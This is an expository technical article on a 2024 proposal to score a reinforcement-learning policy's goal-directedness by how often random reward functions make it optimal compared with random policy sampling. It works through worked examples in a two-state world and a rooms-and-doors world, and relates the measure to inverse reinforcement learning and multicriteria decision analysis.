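# Scoring goal-directedness by the fraction of reward functions that make a policy optimal

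## Policies, reward functions and why being optimal for something is not enough

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to act in ways that bring about a particular outcome. People ascribe it to animals, to each other and to some machines, but not to falling rocks, and they have no agreed test for it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards, suggests a test based on whether behaviour maximises something. Every behaviour does, so a yes-or-no version of this test fails. A 2024 proposal instead measures the share of possible goals for which a system's behaviour is the best available, and compares it with the share for behaviour picked at random.

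Goal-directedness matters to people who worry about advanced AI because, as Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a system can only pursue an unintended goal if it pursues goals at all. They also note that the most rigorous existing definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute for realistic systems. Their measure needs only a few standard concepts.

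### A world with two states

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a simplified model of acting in a world. It has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the next state given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing that happened before the present state affects those probabilities. Textbooks usually include rewards in the MDP, but here they are specified separately so that they can vary while the world stays the same.

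Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions in each, "stay" and "switch". Staying always keeps the current state, and switching always moves to the other one. All later hand calculations start from this world.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, and "policy" here means a deterministic one unless stated otherwise. With two choices in A and two in B, the world has four policies. "Switch, stay" switches in A and stays in B. The number of policies grows quickly with the size of the world. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ policies, a little over a million.

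A reward function can assign numbers to states or to transitions. With state rewards, the system receives a state's reward each time it arrives there, and staying in B counts as arriving again. With transition rewards, going from A to B can have a different reward from staying in B, although both end in B. The two-state world has two state rewards or four transition rewards to specify. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) follow the usual convention of allowing rewards on states, state-action pairs or full transitions, but not on history.

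Rewards keep coming, step after step, so a comparison of policies needs a way of adding them up. The standard way multiplies a reward by a number γ, the discount factor, for every step of delay. The value of a policy from a given state is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the first step, r₂ from the second, and so on. (Where chance plays a part, the value is the average of this sum.) At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full; at exactly 1 the sum can be infinite, so calculations normally stop short of it.

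Suppose arriving in B gives a reward of 1, arriving in A gives 0, and γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step then has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The results for the four policies are as follows.

| Action in A, action in B | Resulting behaviour | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | remains where it starts | 0 | 10 |
| stay, switch | settles in A | 0 | 0 |
| switch, stay | settles in B | 10 | 10 |
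| switch, switch | alternates forever | 5.26 | 4.74 |

A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Only "switch, stay" meets this definition. "Stay, stay" does as well as any policy from B, but it earns nothing from A. Abel and colleagues only require a policy to do best from one fixed starting state.

Optimality also depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose moving from A to B gives a reward of −1, staying in B gives 1, and the other two moves give 0. Starting from A, switching and then staying in B has a discounted return of −1 + γ/(1 − γ), which is positive only when γ is above one half. So with the same rewards, "stay, stay" is optimal for low γ and "switch, stay" for high γ. For this reason, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines the set of optimal policies as a function of both the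 reward function and the discount factor.

### Every policy is optimal for something

A policy does not necessarily have a goal just because some reward function makes it optimal. If the reward function is zero everywhere, every policy has value zero, so all four are optimal. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is maximising. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the all-zero function is always among the solutions, however skilled the agent is.

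Every policy is still optimal for some reward function even if we exclude the all-zero function, which expresses no preference. For any policy, we can assign a reward of 0 to each action it takes and −1 to every other action. For "switch, switch", this means that switching gets 0 and staying gets −1 in both states. The policy's value is zero from either state. Any other policy stays in at least one state, where it gets −1, and it can't make up the loss because no reward is positive. "Switch, switch" is therefore the only optimal policy. The same construction works for any policy in any MDP, including one whose actions were chosen by tossing coins.

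*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this recipe in the proof of a more general result about which sets of policies a reward function can make optimal. Given a non-empty set of acceptable actions for each state, some reward function makes exactly the policies that keep to those actions optimal. No other set of policies can be the full set of optimal ones. In the two-state world there are three choices in A (stay, switch or either) and three in B, so there are nine possible sets: four with a single policy, four with two, and one with all four. "Stay, stay" and "switch, switch" can't be the only two optimal policies, because a reward function that makes both optimal must make the two actions equally good in each state, and then the remaining two policies are optimal as well. Abel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which making three of four policies optimal makes the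 fourth optimal too. Reward functions are therefore limited in which groups of policies they can make optimal, but any single policy can be the only optimal one for some reward function.

If rewards can depend only on the state, then whenever A and B have different rewards in the two-state world, the only optimal policy is to go to the state with the higher reward and stay there. That policy is "switch, stay" if the state is B and "stay, switch" if it is A. The other two policies are optimal only when A and B have exactly the same reward. But assigning equal rewards still gives a valid reward function, so all four policies still pass the test as stated. The restriction also makes some purposes impossible to single out. For example, a guard's purpose may be to walk back and forth between two posts, but no assignment of rewards to the posts alone makes that the only optimal policy.

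The same problem arose earlier in arguments about AI risk, where it concerns expected utility. An agent's expected utility is the average of the numbers it assigns to outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Certain theorems show that an agent whose preferences obey a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility, and some writers concluded that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) restates his objection with the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. If whatever the creature in fact does in each situation, given the entire history of the world so far, has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0, then its twitching perfectly maximises expected utility.

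Richard Ngo, who later co-authored the 2024 proposal, had largely sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. The trip wastes $150 if the traveller cares only about which city they are in, but there is nothing to criticise if they care about whole histories, since some people like round trips. Ngo saw no good way to rule out preferences over histories, because ordinary goals take that form. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and you can't tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether that has happened. He added that nobody returns to exactly the same state, since the traveller comes home older and with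 new memories. An MDP avoids this last difficulty because whoever defines the states decides what counts as being back in A, and that decision can matter a great deal.

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function but denies that much follows from it, for two reasons. First, the fact that a maximiser could behave in any way doesn't make every behaviour equally likely, and probability matters here more than logical possibility. Second, a system is consistent when its behaviour fits the preferences actually at work inside it, so an observer who can rationalise the behaviour hasn't shown that the system is consistent. The 2024 proposal in effect takes up only the first point, because it scores policies without examining the mechanism that produces them.

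### The intentional stance

Scoring policies this way assumes that goal-directedness can show in behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of this assumption. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how to predict the moves of a chess computer. One could trace the physics of its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. One could work through its program, assuming it runs as designed, but this was already too hard for the best machines of the day. Or one could work out the best move for a player who wanted to win and knew the position, and predict that the computer will make it. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance. One can adopt it without deciding whether the machine really has desires, and the only reason to do so is that it predicts the machine's moves successfully.

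Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a method for predicting an object's behaviour. We treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988, abstract). The method works extremely well on people, quite well on mice and to a small extent on thermostats, and Dennett reports that an electrician used it on lightning.

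On this view, attributing a goal to something is justified only if it helps us predict what that thing will do. If we say that a chess computer wants to win, we can predict its replies in positions that nobody has seen before. Saying that a twitching system wants to make exactly those twitches doesn't help us predict anything, because we need the list of twitches before we can state the goal. The two-state world shows a weaker form of the same contrast. The fact that B is better than A accounts for both actions of "switch, stay", whereas a reward function for "switch, switch" has to assign a value to each move separately. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, argues that everything maximises some utility function, but that when it is a good idea to model a thing as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling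 it.

Xu and Rivera build on this and call a system goal-directed when "having a goal" describes it well, with a reward function representing the goal. They take Dennett to hold, roughly, that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. That reading fits his 1971 paper, where a thing counts as an intentional system only relative to someone's attempts to predict it. It fits his 1981 essay less well, because there he calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, though one visible only to those who adopt the intentional strategy. The measure doesn't depend on whether such a fact exists.

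An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance attributes a particular goal and checks the predictions. Xu and Rivera instead count how many goals a policy would serve, because they expect a goal-directed policy to be good at many reward functions, which would indicate an ability to generalise across states and tasks. That expectation goes beyond Dennett's argument and is less secure.

### The proposal and its two names

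The score compares how often two methods produce a given policy. The first method draws a reward function at random and finds the policy that is optimal for it, choosing at random if several tie. Repeated many times, this produces some policies often and others hardly ever. The second method uses no reward function and picks an action at random in each state. In the two-state world, it produces each of the four policies a quarter of the time. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the first method produces it more often than the second.

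Neither of the earlier constructions is a problem for this score. The all-zero reward function makes every policy optimal, so it can't raise one policy's score above another's. A reward function tailored to a particular policy can still be sampled, but every policy has one, so having one doesn't distinguish a policy from the others.

Dylan Xu, Ngo and Martín Soto published the idea on 18 March 2024 in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place. Xu had worked on it during a research fellowship with Ngo as mentor. A second post that spring, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, describes a test of the measure on a simulated taxi. The paper by Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera followed in October, and they presented it as a poster at a workshop on safe and trustworthy agents at NeurIPS, a leading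 machine-learning conference. They name the work of Turner and colleagues as a substantial inspiration. Turner's group had studied what optimal policies tend to do given a distribution over reward functions, whereas the new measure scores a given policy by how readily such a distribution would produce it.

The two posts call the resulting ratio "coherence", and the paper calls nearly the same ratio "goal-directedness". The second post also distinguishes slightly between the two terms. It calls a policy goal-directed if it looks optimal for reward functions in general, and coherent if it looks optimal for reward functions that concentrate on a few states or moves, though according to a footnote this usage is loose. Xu and Rivera note that elsewhere "coherence" roughly means that an agent doesn't contradict itself in pursuit of a goal. In 2019, Ngo had recommended that people give up formal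 coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, partly because that word is plainly subjective.

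## The set of reward functions that make a policy optimal, and how its size is measured

How often random sampling produces a policy depends on how many reward functions make that policy optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) identified these reward functions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted a single reward function, so the size of the set was a problem, which they called degeneracy. They suggested heuristics for choosing one, such as picking a reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. The 2024 proposal instead measures the size of the whole set.

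### Optimality as a list of inequalities

For a fixed world, policy and discount factor, value is a weighted sum of rewards. In the two-state world, the rewards are *a* for staying in A, *b* for staying in B, *x* for moving from A to B, and *y* for moving from B to A. Starting from A with γ = 0.9, the policy "switch, switch" earns *x* at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, with a total discounted weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26. It earns *y* at the steps in between, with a total weight of 4.74, so its value is 5.26*x* + 4.74*y*. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* applies the same idea to state rewards. It calls the list of weights a visit distribution, which records the discounted number of times a policy visits each state.

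By a standard result, a policy is optimal exactly when no one-step departure improves on it, where a departure means taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. In a world with ten states and four actions in each, we can therefore check whether a policy is optimal with 30 comparisons, instead of comparing its weighted sum with those of over a million other policies.

In the two-state world, "stay, stay" has to pass two such comparisons. Staying in A forever is worth a/(1 − γ), and switching once and then staying in B is worth x + γb/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives the condition for A, and the same reasoning gives the condition for B:

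a ≥ (1 − γ)x + γb

b ≥ (1 − γ)y + γa

Ng and Russell's general condition has the same form. Let R be the list of state rewards, M the table of transition probabilities under the policy, and N the corresponding table for always taking some particular action. The policy is optimal exactly when

(M − N)(I − γM)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds for the table N of every action, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γM)⁻¹R is the list of the policy's values, one for each state. Multiplying that list by M gives the value to expect after one step of the policy, and multiplying it by N gives the value to expect after taking the other action instead. Each line of the inequality is therefore a one-step departure from one state. Ng and Russell also count the reward of the state where the agent starts, but this is the same for every action and cancels, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture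 slides, shows in the proof.

A reward function is a point in a space with one axis for each reward. Every inequality in the list is linear and holds with equality when all rewards are zero, so the points that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The points that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone. If a reward function is in the cone, so is every positive multiple of it, because scaling all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best. The cone is convex, so a policy that is optimal for two reward functions is also optimal for their sum.

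Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this set the policy's behavioural equivalence class and work out an example on a grid of six cells. Five cells are white, one is grey, and the run ends in the top left corner. Each white cell has reward w, and the grey cell has reward g. The policy takes the long way round from the top right corner to avoid the grey cell. With γ = 0.9, all the inequalities for this policy reduce to two. The reward w must not be positive, or the agent would do better to keep walking than to finish. And g must be at most (1 + γ² + γ³)w = 2.539w, so the detour is justified only if the penalty for the grey cell is at least about two and a half times that for a white one. In the plane with axes w and g, these two conditions define a narrow wedge with its tip at the origin.

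### Measuring a set of infinite volume

A cone goes on forever, so its volume is infinite, or zero if the cone is completely flat. We can therefore measure its size only as the share it takes up of something finite, such as a cube or the surface of a sphere centred on the origin, or as the probability that a distribution over reward functions gives it.

These choices lead to different numbers. Brown and Niekum's wedge covers 6.0% of the directions around a circle, but only 4.9% of the area of a square centred on the origin, because more of a square's area lies towards its corners and this wedge is closer to an axis than to a corner. Xu and Rivera draw every transition reward independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to using a cube. They justify the range by noting that rescaling a reward function doesn't change its optimal policies. This means it doesn't matter whether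 rewards run up to 1 or to 100, but it doesn't justify choosing a cube over a sphere or drawing the rewards independently, both of which affect the score.

Xu and Rivera also want to give credit to policies that are almost optimal, since no real agent is exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward function. They suggest drawing a tolerance ε between 0 and 1 and accepting a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. If ε is an absolute amount, the reward functions that pass no longer form a cone, because the scale of the rewards matters: dividing all rewards by a thousand brings every policy within almost any tolerance. Measuring the shortfall as a proportion of the gap in expected reward between the best and worst policies would avoid this.

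### Optimality probability and dominated behaviour

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* expresses the share of reward functions as a probability. For any distribution over reward functions, it defines the optimality probability of an action in a given state as the chance that at least one optimal policy takes that action there. The optimality probability of a set of visit distributions is likewise the chance that at least one policy producing one of them is optimal. For a whole policy, the matching quantity is the chance that a reward function drawn from the distribution lies in the policy's cone, the set of reward functions that make it optimal.

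Some behaviour has a cone with no thickness. The same paper calls a way of behaving from a given state dominated if it is never the single best one, for any reward function and any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Its example is moving back and forth between two states when the agent could also stay in either of them. The two-state world with state rewards shows why. Starting from A with γ = 0.9, the value of alternating forever equals 0.474 times the value of staying in A plus 0.526 times the value of going to B and staying there. This holds for any rewards on the two states, because the weights depend only on the visit distributions. An average of two numbers can't be greater than both, so alternating can tie for best but can't be the single best. With transition rewards it can be, because the two moves between A and B then have their own rewards.

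Domination concerns behaviour from one starting state, so a policy can fail to be uniquely optimal even though none of its behaviour is dominated. Under state rewards, for example, remaining in A is best from A when A has the higher reward, and remaining in B is best from B when B does, so the policy "stay, stay" can't be uniquely optimal from both states. If the two rewards are drawn independently from a continuous range, each of these behaviours is optimal from its own state with probability 1/2, but the policy that combines them is optimal with probability 0. A score for whole policies therefore depends on whether their actions in different states serve the same goal, which a score for one starting state doesn't measure.

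### Ties, and the probability of drawing a policy

Xu and Rivera use a policy's draw probability, which is the chance of obtaining it by sampling a reward function and then picking one of that function's optimal policies at random. This can differ from the policy's optimality probability, the chance that it is optimal for the sampled function. If three policies tie as optimal for a reward function, that function counts fully toward each policy's optimality probability but only one third toward each policy's draw probability. Draw probabilities therefore add up to 1, while optimality probabilities add up to the average number of optimal policies, which is greater than 1 if ties ever occur.

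Suppose each state in the two-state world gets a reward of 0 or 1, decided by its own fair coin flip. Half the time, A and B get the same reward and all four policies are optimal. A quarter of the time, A has the higher reward and only "stay, switch" is optimal. In the remaining quarter, B has the higher reward and only "switch, stay" is optimal.

| Policy | Optimality probability | Draw probability |
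|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| stay, switch | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| switch, stay | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| switch, switch | 1/2 | 1/8 |

"Switch, stay" has one and a half times the optimality probability of "switch, switch", and three times the draw probability. The choice of measure therefore affects a score when ties are common, for instance when most rewards are zero.

With independent transition rewards from a continuous range, ties have probability zero and the two quantities agree. A tie requires two weighted sums of rewards to be exactly equal, which happens only on the flat boundaries between cones. Xu and Rivera note that if two routes to a valuable state are equally good, a tiny change to the rewards along one of them makes half of the optimal policies suboptimal. A policy that tosses a coin between two actions also has an optimality probability of zero under such a distribution, because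 it is optimal only when both actions are equally good.

### The two-state world worked out

Now let a, b, x and y be independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

At γ = 0, staying in A is better than switching if a is greater than x, which happens half the time. The same is true of B, independently, so each of the four policies is optimal with probability 1/4.

As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy becomes the one that reaches the repeating cycle with the highest average reward, and rewards collected on the way there stop mattering. This world has three cycles: staying in A, with average reward a; staying in B, with average reward b; and alternating, with average reward (x + y)/2. If a is highest, the optimal policy is "stay, switch", which goes to A and remains there. If b is highest, it is "switch, stay". If alternating has the highest average, it is "switch, switch". "Stay, stay" could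 be optimal only if a and b were exactly equal, so its probability falls to 0.

To find how often alternating wins, write m for (x + y)/2. The chance that a uniform reward between −1 and 1 falls below m is (1 + m)/2, so the chance that a and b both do is (1 + m)²/4. We then average this over m. The average of m is 0. The average of m² is 1/6, because a single reward has a mean square of 1/3 and averaging two independent rewards halves it. So the probability for "switch, switch" is

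(1 + 0 + 1/6)/4 = 7/24, or about 29%.

The remaining 17/24 splits equally between "stay, switch" and "switch, stay" because A and B are symmetrical, so each gets 17/48, or about 35%. Alternating is optimal for slightly less than a third of reward functions because an average of two rewards is less likely to be extreme than a single reward.

For discount factors in between, the regions where each policy is optimal can be drawn in a square, with x and y held fixed, a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical one, both running from −1 to 1. Alternating forever is worth (x + γy)/(1 + γ) per step starting from A, and (y + γx)/(1 + γ) starting from B. These two values are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point P. "Switch, switch" is optimal when neither a nor b exceeds the corresponding coordinate of P, which is the rectangle below and to the left of P. The boundary lines of the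 two inequalities for "stay, stay" cross at P, and the policy is optimal in the wedge between them that opens towards the top right corner. In the rest of the square, one of the other two policies is optimal. As γ rises towards 1, the angle of the wedge shrinks to zero.

Let p be the distance from P to the right edge and q the distance from P to the top edge. The wedge is a rectangle of area pq with two triangles cut off, so its area is pq − γp²/2 − γq²/2. Dividing by the area of the square, which is 4, and averaging over x and y gives the probability for "stay, stay":

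(1 − γ)(3 + 4γ) / (12(1 + γ))

The averaging uses only two facts, that (1 − x)² has a mean of 4/3 and that (1 − x)(1 − y) has a mean of 1. The rectangle for "switch, switch" gives, in the same way,

(3 + 8γ + 3γ²) / (12(1 + γ)²)

and the other two policies again split what is left. At γ = 0.9, the formula for "stay, stay" comes to 0.1 × 6.6/(12 × 1.9) = 0.029, or about 3%.

| Policy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
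|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 25% | 13.9% | 2.9% | 0% |
| stay, switch | 25% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| switch, stay | 25% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| switch, switch | 25% | 28.7% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

"Stay, stay" scores low because it is optimal only when the agent would gain little by leaving whichever state it starts in. At γ = 0.9, the inequalities allow a and b to differ by at most 0.2, out of a possible 2. If they differ by more, the agent does better by giving up one step's reward to reach the better state. This fits the ordinary idea that something with a goal gets to the same place from different starting points.

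In this world, the measure mainly distinguishes the one inert policy from the other three, which have similar scores. "Switch, switch" is the most probable of the four policies for any discount factor between 0 and one half, and the three are equal at one half. At γ = 0.9, "switch, switch" scores about five percentage points lower than going to B and staying there. Such a small difference is reasonable if moving back and forth can itself be a goal, as it is for a guard, and transition rewards allow for that.

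### Why average return can't replace the count

A policy's average return over all reward functions can't be used to score its goal-directedness, because the average is the same for every policy. The value of "switch, switch" from A is 5.26x + 4.74y, which averages zero because x and y each average zero. The same is true of any policy in any MDP if every reward has a mean of zero. If the rewards share some other mean, all policies still have the same average return, because every policy's weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). For example, if the mean is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, every policy's average return is 5.

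How widely a policy's return varies across reward functions is also a poor guide to how often the policy is optimal. At γ = 0.9, the return of "stay, stay" has a standard deviation of 5.8 from either state, and no other policy exceeds that from any state. The standard deviation for "switch, switch" is only 4.1, yet "stay, stay" is optimal about a tenth as often as "switch, switch". The return of "stay, stay" is high when its starting state has a high reward, but on most of those reward functions some other policy has an equal return from that state and a higher return from the other.

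The count works because it compares policies on the same reward function before averaging. Choosing the best and then averaging gives a different result from averaging and then choosing the best. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses the same fact to measure how much control a state gives an agent. A reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 averages 1/2, but the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so an agent that can choose between two destinations does better on average than an agent with only one. This measure scores a state by how much reward the best policy could get from it, while optimality probability scores a policy by how often it is the best one.

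### Earlier uses in decision analysis and inverse reinforcement learning

Decision analysts had measured the same kind of set decades earlier. They needed to choose between options, such as airport sites that differ in cost, noise and travel time, when nobody had agreed how much each criterion should count. Charnetski and Soland (1977), in *Multiple attribute decision making with partial information*, proposed a "comparative hypervolume criterion", which compares options by the volume of weightings that favour them, estimated by random simulation. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, developed a related method for groups of decision makers who don't state their preferences. It gives each option an acceptability index, which measures the variety of valuations that would make it the preferred option.

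An option's total score is the sum of its scores on the criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's weight, just as a policy's value is the sum of its discounted visits, each multiplied by a reward. Options correspond to policies, and weights correspond to rewards. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes the current procedure, in which a program repeatedly draws random weights, ranks the options under each draw and records how often each option takes each rank. The share of first places corresponds to an optimality probability. The weights usually can't be negative and add up to 1, so the set of all weightings has finite volume, unlike the set of all reward functions. Analysts still have to choose a probability distribution over the weightings, and *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability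 Analysis* (2023) addresses that choice.

Lahdelma and colleagues also compute a central weight vector for each option, which is the average of all the weightings that put it first. It describes the typical preferences of someone who would choose that option. The equivalent for a policy would be the average reward function in its cone, which would give a rough picture of what the policy is good for. Xu and Rivera's score doesn't include this, so it measures how many goals a policy serves but not which ones. Unlike their score, the acceptability index isn't interpreted as a measure of goal-directedness. A high index means that an airport site would suit people with many different priorities.

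*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) uses the volume to choose demonstrations for teaching a machine by inverse reinforcement learning. A teacher demonstrates what to do from certain starting points, and each demonstration rules out the reward functions under which a different action would have been better. The program draws random reward weights from a cube, counts how many are still consistent with the demonstrations, and picks the next demonstration to reduce that number as much as possible. Once the demonstrations cover every state, the share of weights still consistent equals the policy's optimality probability under a uniform distribution over the cube. To perform about as well with randomly chosen demonstrations, a learner needed 16 times as many on two of the four navigation tasks and 8 times as many on the other two.

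Cakmak and Lopes wanted the volume to be small, because then the learner knows what the teacher wants. The 2024 measure gives a larger volume a higher score. Each choice suits its purpose, but together they imply that the policies with the highest scores are the ones whose goals are hardest to identify. Even someone who has seen everything such a policy does must still choose from a large set of possible reward functions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) sorts existing methods for choosing into three groups: those that pick a member of the set arbitrarily, those that guard against the worst member, and those that minimise the average loss under a prior distribution over rewards. Only the third group needs a distribution over rewards, which is also needed to measure the set as a fraction of all reward functions.

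Brown and Niekum criticised using volumes for two reasons. First, if a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the only consistent reward functions are those that make the actions exactly equal. These have zero volume, so the program stops even though many different reward functions remain. Second, finding the exact volume of such a region is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient method, and simple random sampling fails when there are many dimensions. They compared the sampling method with their own, which works directly with the inequalities, on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight reward weights. With ten million samples, the sampling method took almost three hours on average, and the learner still chose wrong actions in 19% of states. Their method took about a second, and the learner chose wrong actions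 in 0.7% of states.

Their method avoids the problem by never computing a volume, so it can't be used to measure one. A world with ten states and four actions in each has 40 transition rewards, five times as many dimensions as in that test. It also has more than a million policies, and their probabilities of being drawn sum to 1, so the average policy appears less than once in a million samples.

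## Comparing a policy with random policies

A draw probability means little on its own because it depends on how many policies the world allows. A draw probability of one per cent is high in a world with a million policies but low in a world with four. Xu and Rivera therefore divide a policy's draw probability by the probability of picking that policy at random.

### The score G

Chance here means uniform policy sampling, or UPS, the method that picks actions at random. In a world with N policies, UPS produces each one with probability 1/N. The method that starts from random rewards is uniform reward sampling, or URS. The score of a policy π is

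G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = N × P(π | URS)

where P(π | URS) is the policy's draw probability.

A score of 0 means that URS never produces the policy, a score of 1 means that URS produces it exactly as often as UPS does, and a score of 50 means that URS produces it 50 times as often. The probabilities of drawing each policy add up to 1, so the average score over all the policies in a world is always 1, and some policies can score above 1 only if others score below it. In any particular world the score can't exceed N, although Xu and Rivera describe it as running from zero to infinity. A policy would reach N only if it were the optimal policy for practically every reward function.

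In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, multiplying the draw probabilities by four gives 0.12 for "stay, stay", 1.17 for "switch, switch", and 1.36 for each of the two policies that settle in one state. With four policies, no score can be above 4.

### Rooms and doors

A policy can get a larger score only in a larger world, such as a building with m rooms and n doors in each room. The doors of every room lead to the same n outcomes, such as a kitchen, a garden and a street. The agent starts in one of the rooms, and the run ends when it reaches an outcome. Each outcome's reward is independent of the others. A policy specifies one door for each room, so there are nᵐ policies.

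Ties have probability zero, so one outcome is best, and the only optimal policy goes there from every room. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best one. URS therefore produces each of the n consistent policies with probability 1/n, and it never produces any other policy. A consistent policy scores

G = nᵐ × 1/n = nᵐ⁻¹

and every other policy scores 0.

With one room, the formula gives n⁰ = 1, whichever door the policy takes. A single choice is no evidence of a goal, because someone choosing doors by rolling a die would also have ended up somewhere. With two rooms of eight doors each, a consistent policy scores 8, because a random policy picks the same outcome twice only one time in eight. With five rooms, eight of the 32,768 policies are consistent, and each scores 8⁴ = 4,096. Every extra room multiplies a consistent policy's score by eight, which adds three bits on a logarithmic scale.

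Scores from worlds of different sizes aren't comparable, because G measures how strongly behaviour stands out from chance, and more states give it more opportunities to stand out. An agent that always heads for the garden scores 8 in a building with two rooms and 4,096 in one with five, even though its purpose is the same in both.

The result also depends on attaching rewards to outcomes. If every door in every room had its own independent reward, the best door in one room would be unrelated to the best door in the next, and all 32,768 policies would score 1.

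### Allowing for mistakes

Suppose a policy goes to the garden from four rooms and to the kitchen from the fifth. It scores 0, the same as a policy that goes to a different place from each room, because only a reward function with an exact tie could make it optimal. For nearly optimal policies to score above 0, the sampling method must sometimes produce suboptimal actions.

One way to do this uses ε-greedy policies, which are standard in reinforcement learning. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. Normally it makes this choice again at every step, but here we make it once for each room, so that the result is a fixed policy. A random action can also be the best one, so with ε = 0.2 the policy picks the best door in any given room with probability 0.8 + 0.2/8 = 0.825, and each of the other seven doors with probability 0.025.

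The policy that always goes to the garden arises when the garden is the best outcome, which has probability 1/8, and all five rooms get the best door, which has probability 0.825⁵ = 0.382. (It can also arise from five identical mistakes, but this is too unlikely to affect the result.) Multiplying the two probabilities together, and then by the number of policies, gives a score of about 1,565. For the policy with one slip, the second probability is 0.825⁴ × 0.025 = 0.0116, and the score is about 47. Each further slip divides the score by about 33, the ratio of 0.825 to 0.025, until the policy goes to the same outcome from so few rooms that it is no longer clear which outcome it favours.

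| Rooms leading to the same outcome (the rest all differ) | No mistakes | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 | 1,565 | 231 |
| 4 | 0 | 47 | 26 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| none agree | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A higher ε gives more credit to imperfect policies and less to perfect ones. At ε = 1, every action is random and every policy scores 1. Xu and Rivera draw ε at random between 0 and 1 each time instead of picking a single value. With this method, the consistent policy in this example scores about 780 and the policy with one slip scores about 22.

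Tolerating mistakes also lets more random policies score above the baseline of 1. When no mistakes are tolerated, 8 of the 32,768 policies do. With ε = 0.2, 4,208 (13%) do, although most of these score only about 1.4. A score slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of goal-directedness.

We can measure how much mistakes lower the expected return instead of counting them. In the first published version of the proposal, the sampler drew a percentage, usually a high one, and looked for a policy that achieved that percentage of the best possible return. Xu and Rivera's paper replaces the percentage with the tolerance ε on expected reward. Counting mistakes and measuring lost return give different results. With eight random rewards between −1 and 1, the average gap is 0.22 between the best and second-best outcomes and 1.56 between the best and worst. Averaged over five starting rooms, one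 slip to the second-best outcome lowers the return by about 0.04, and one slip to the worst lowers it by about 0.31. An ε-greedy sampler makes both slips equally often. A sampler based on returns would be much more likely to accept the first, which seems closer to what "nearly optimal" should mean. But the percentage version fails when returns are negative. If the best possible return is −2, then 90% of it is −1.8, which no policy can achieve.

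Xu and Rivera also mention early stopping, which halts the search for the best policy before it finishes. The mistakes then depend on the search algorithm. Value iteration, a common choice, finds the best action for an agent that looks one step ahead, then two steps, and so on. Stopping it early produces short-sighted policies rather than randomly mistaken ones. In the rooms, where a run lasts only one step, value iteration finds the optimal policy immediately, so stopping early would produce no mistakes.

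### Estimating the score with a classifier

One way to estimate a draw probability is to sample many reward functions, solve each one and count how often the policy comes up. This works in the rooms, where each consistent policy comes up in an eighth of the samples. It fails when the probability is spread over many policies, such as the roughly one million in a world with ten states and four actions. To estimate an average policy's probability there to within about 10%, we would need to see it roughly 100 times, which means solving about 100 million reward functions.

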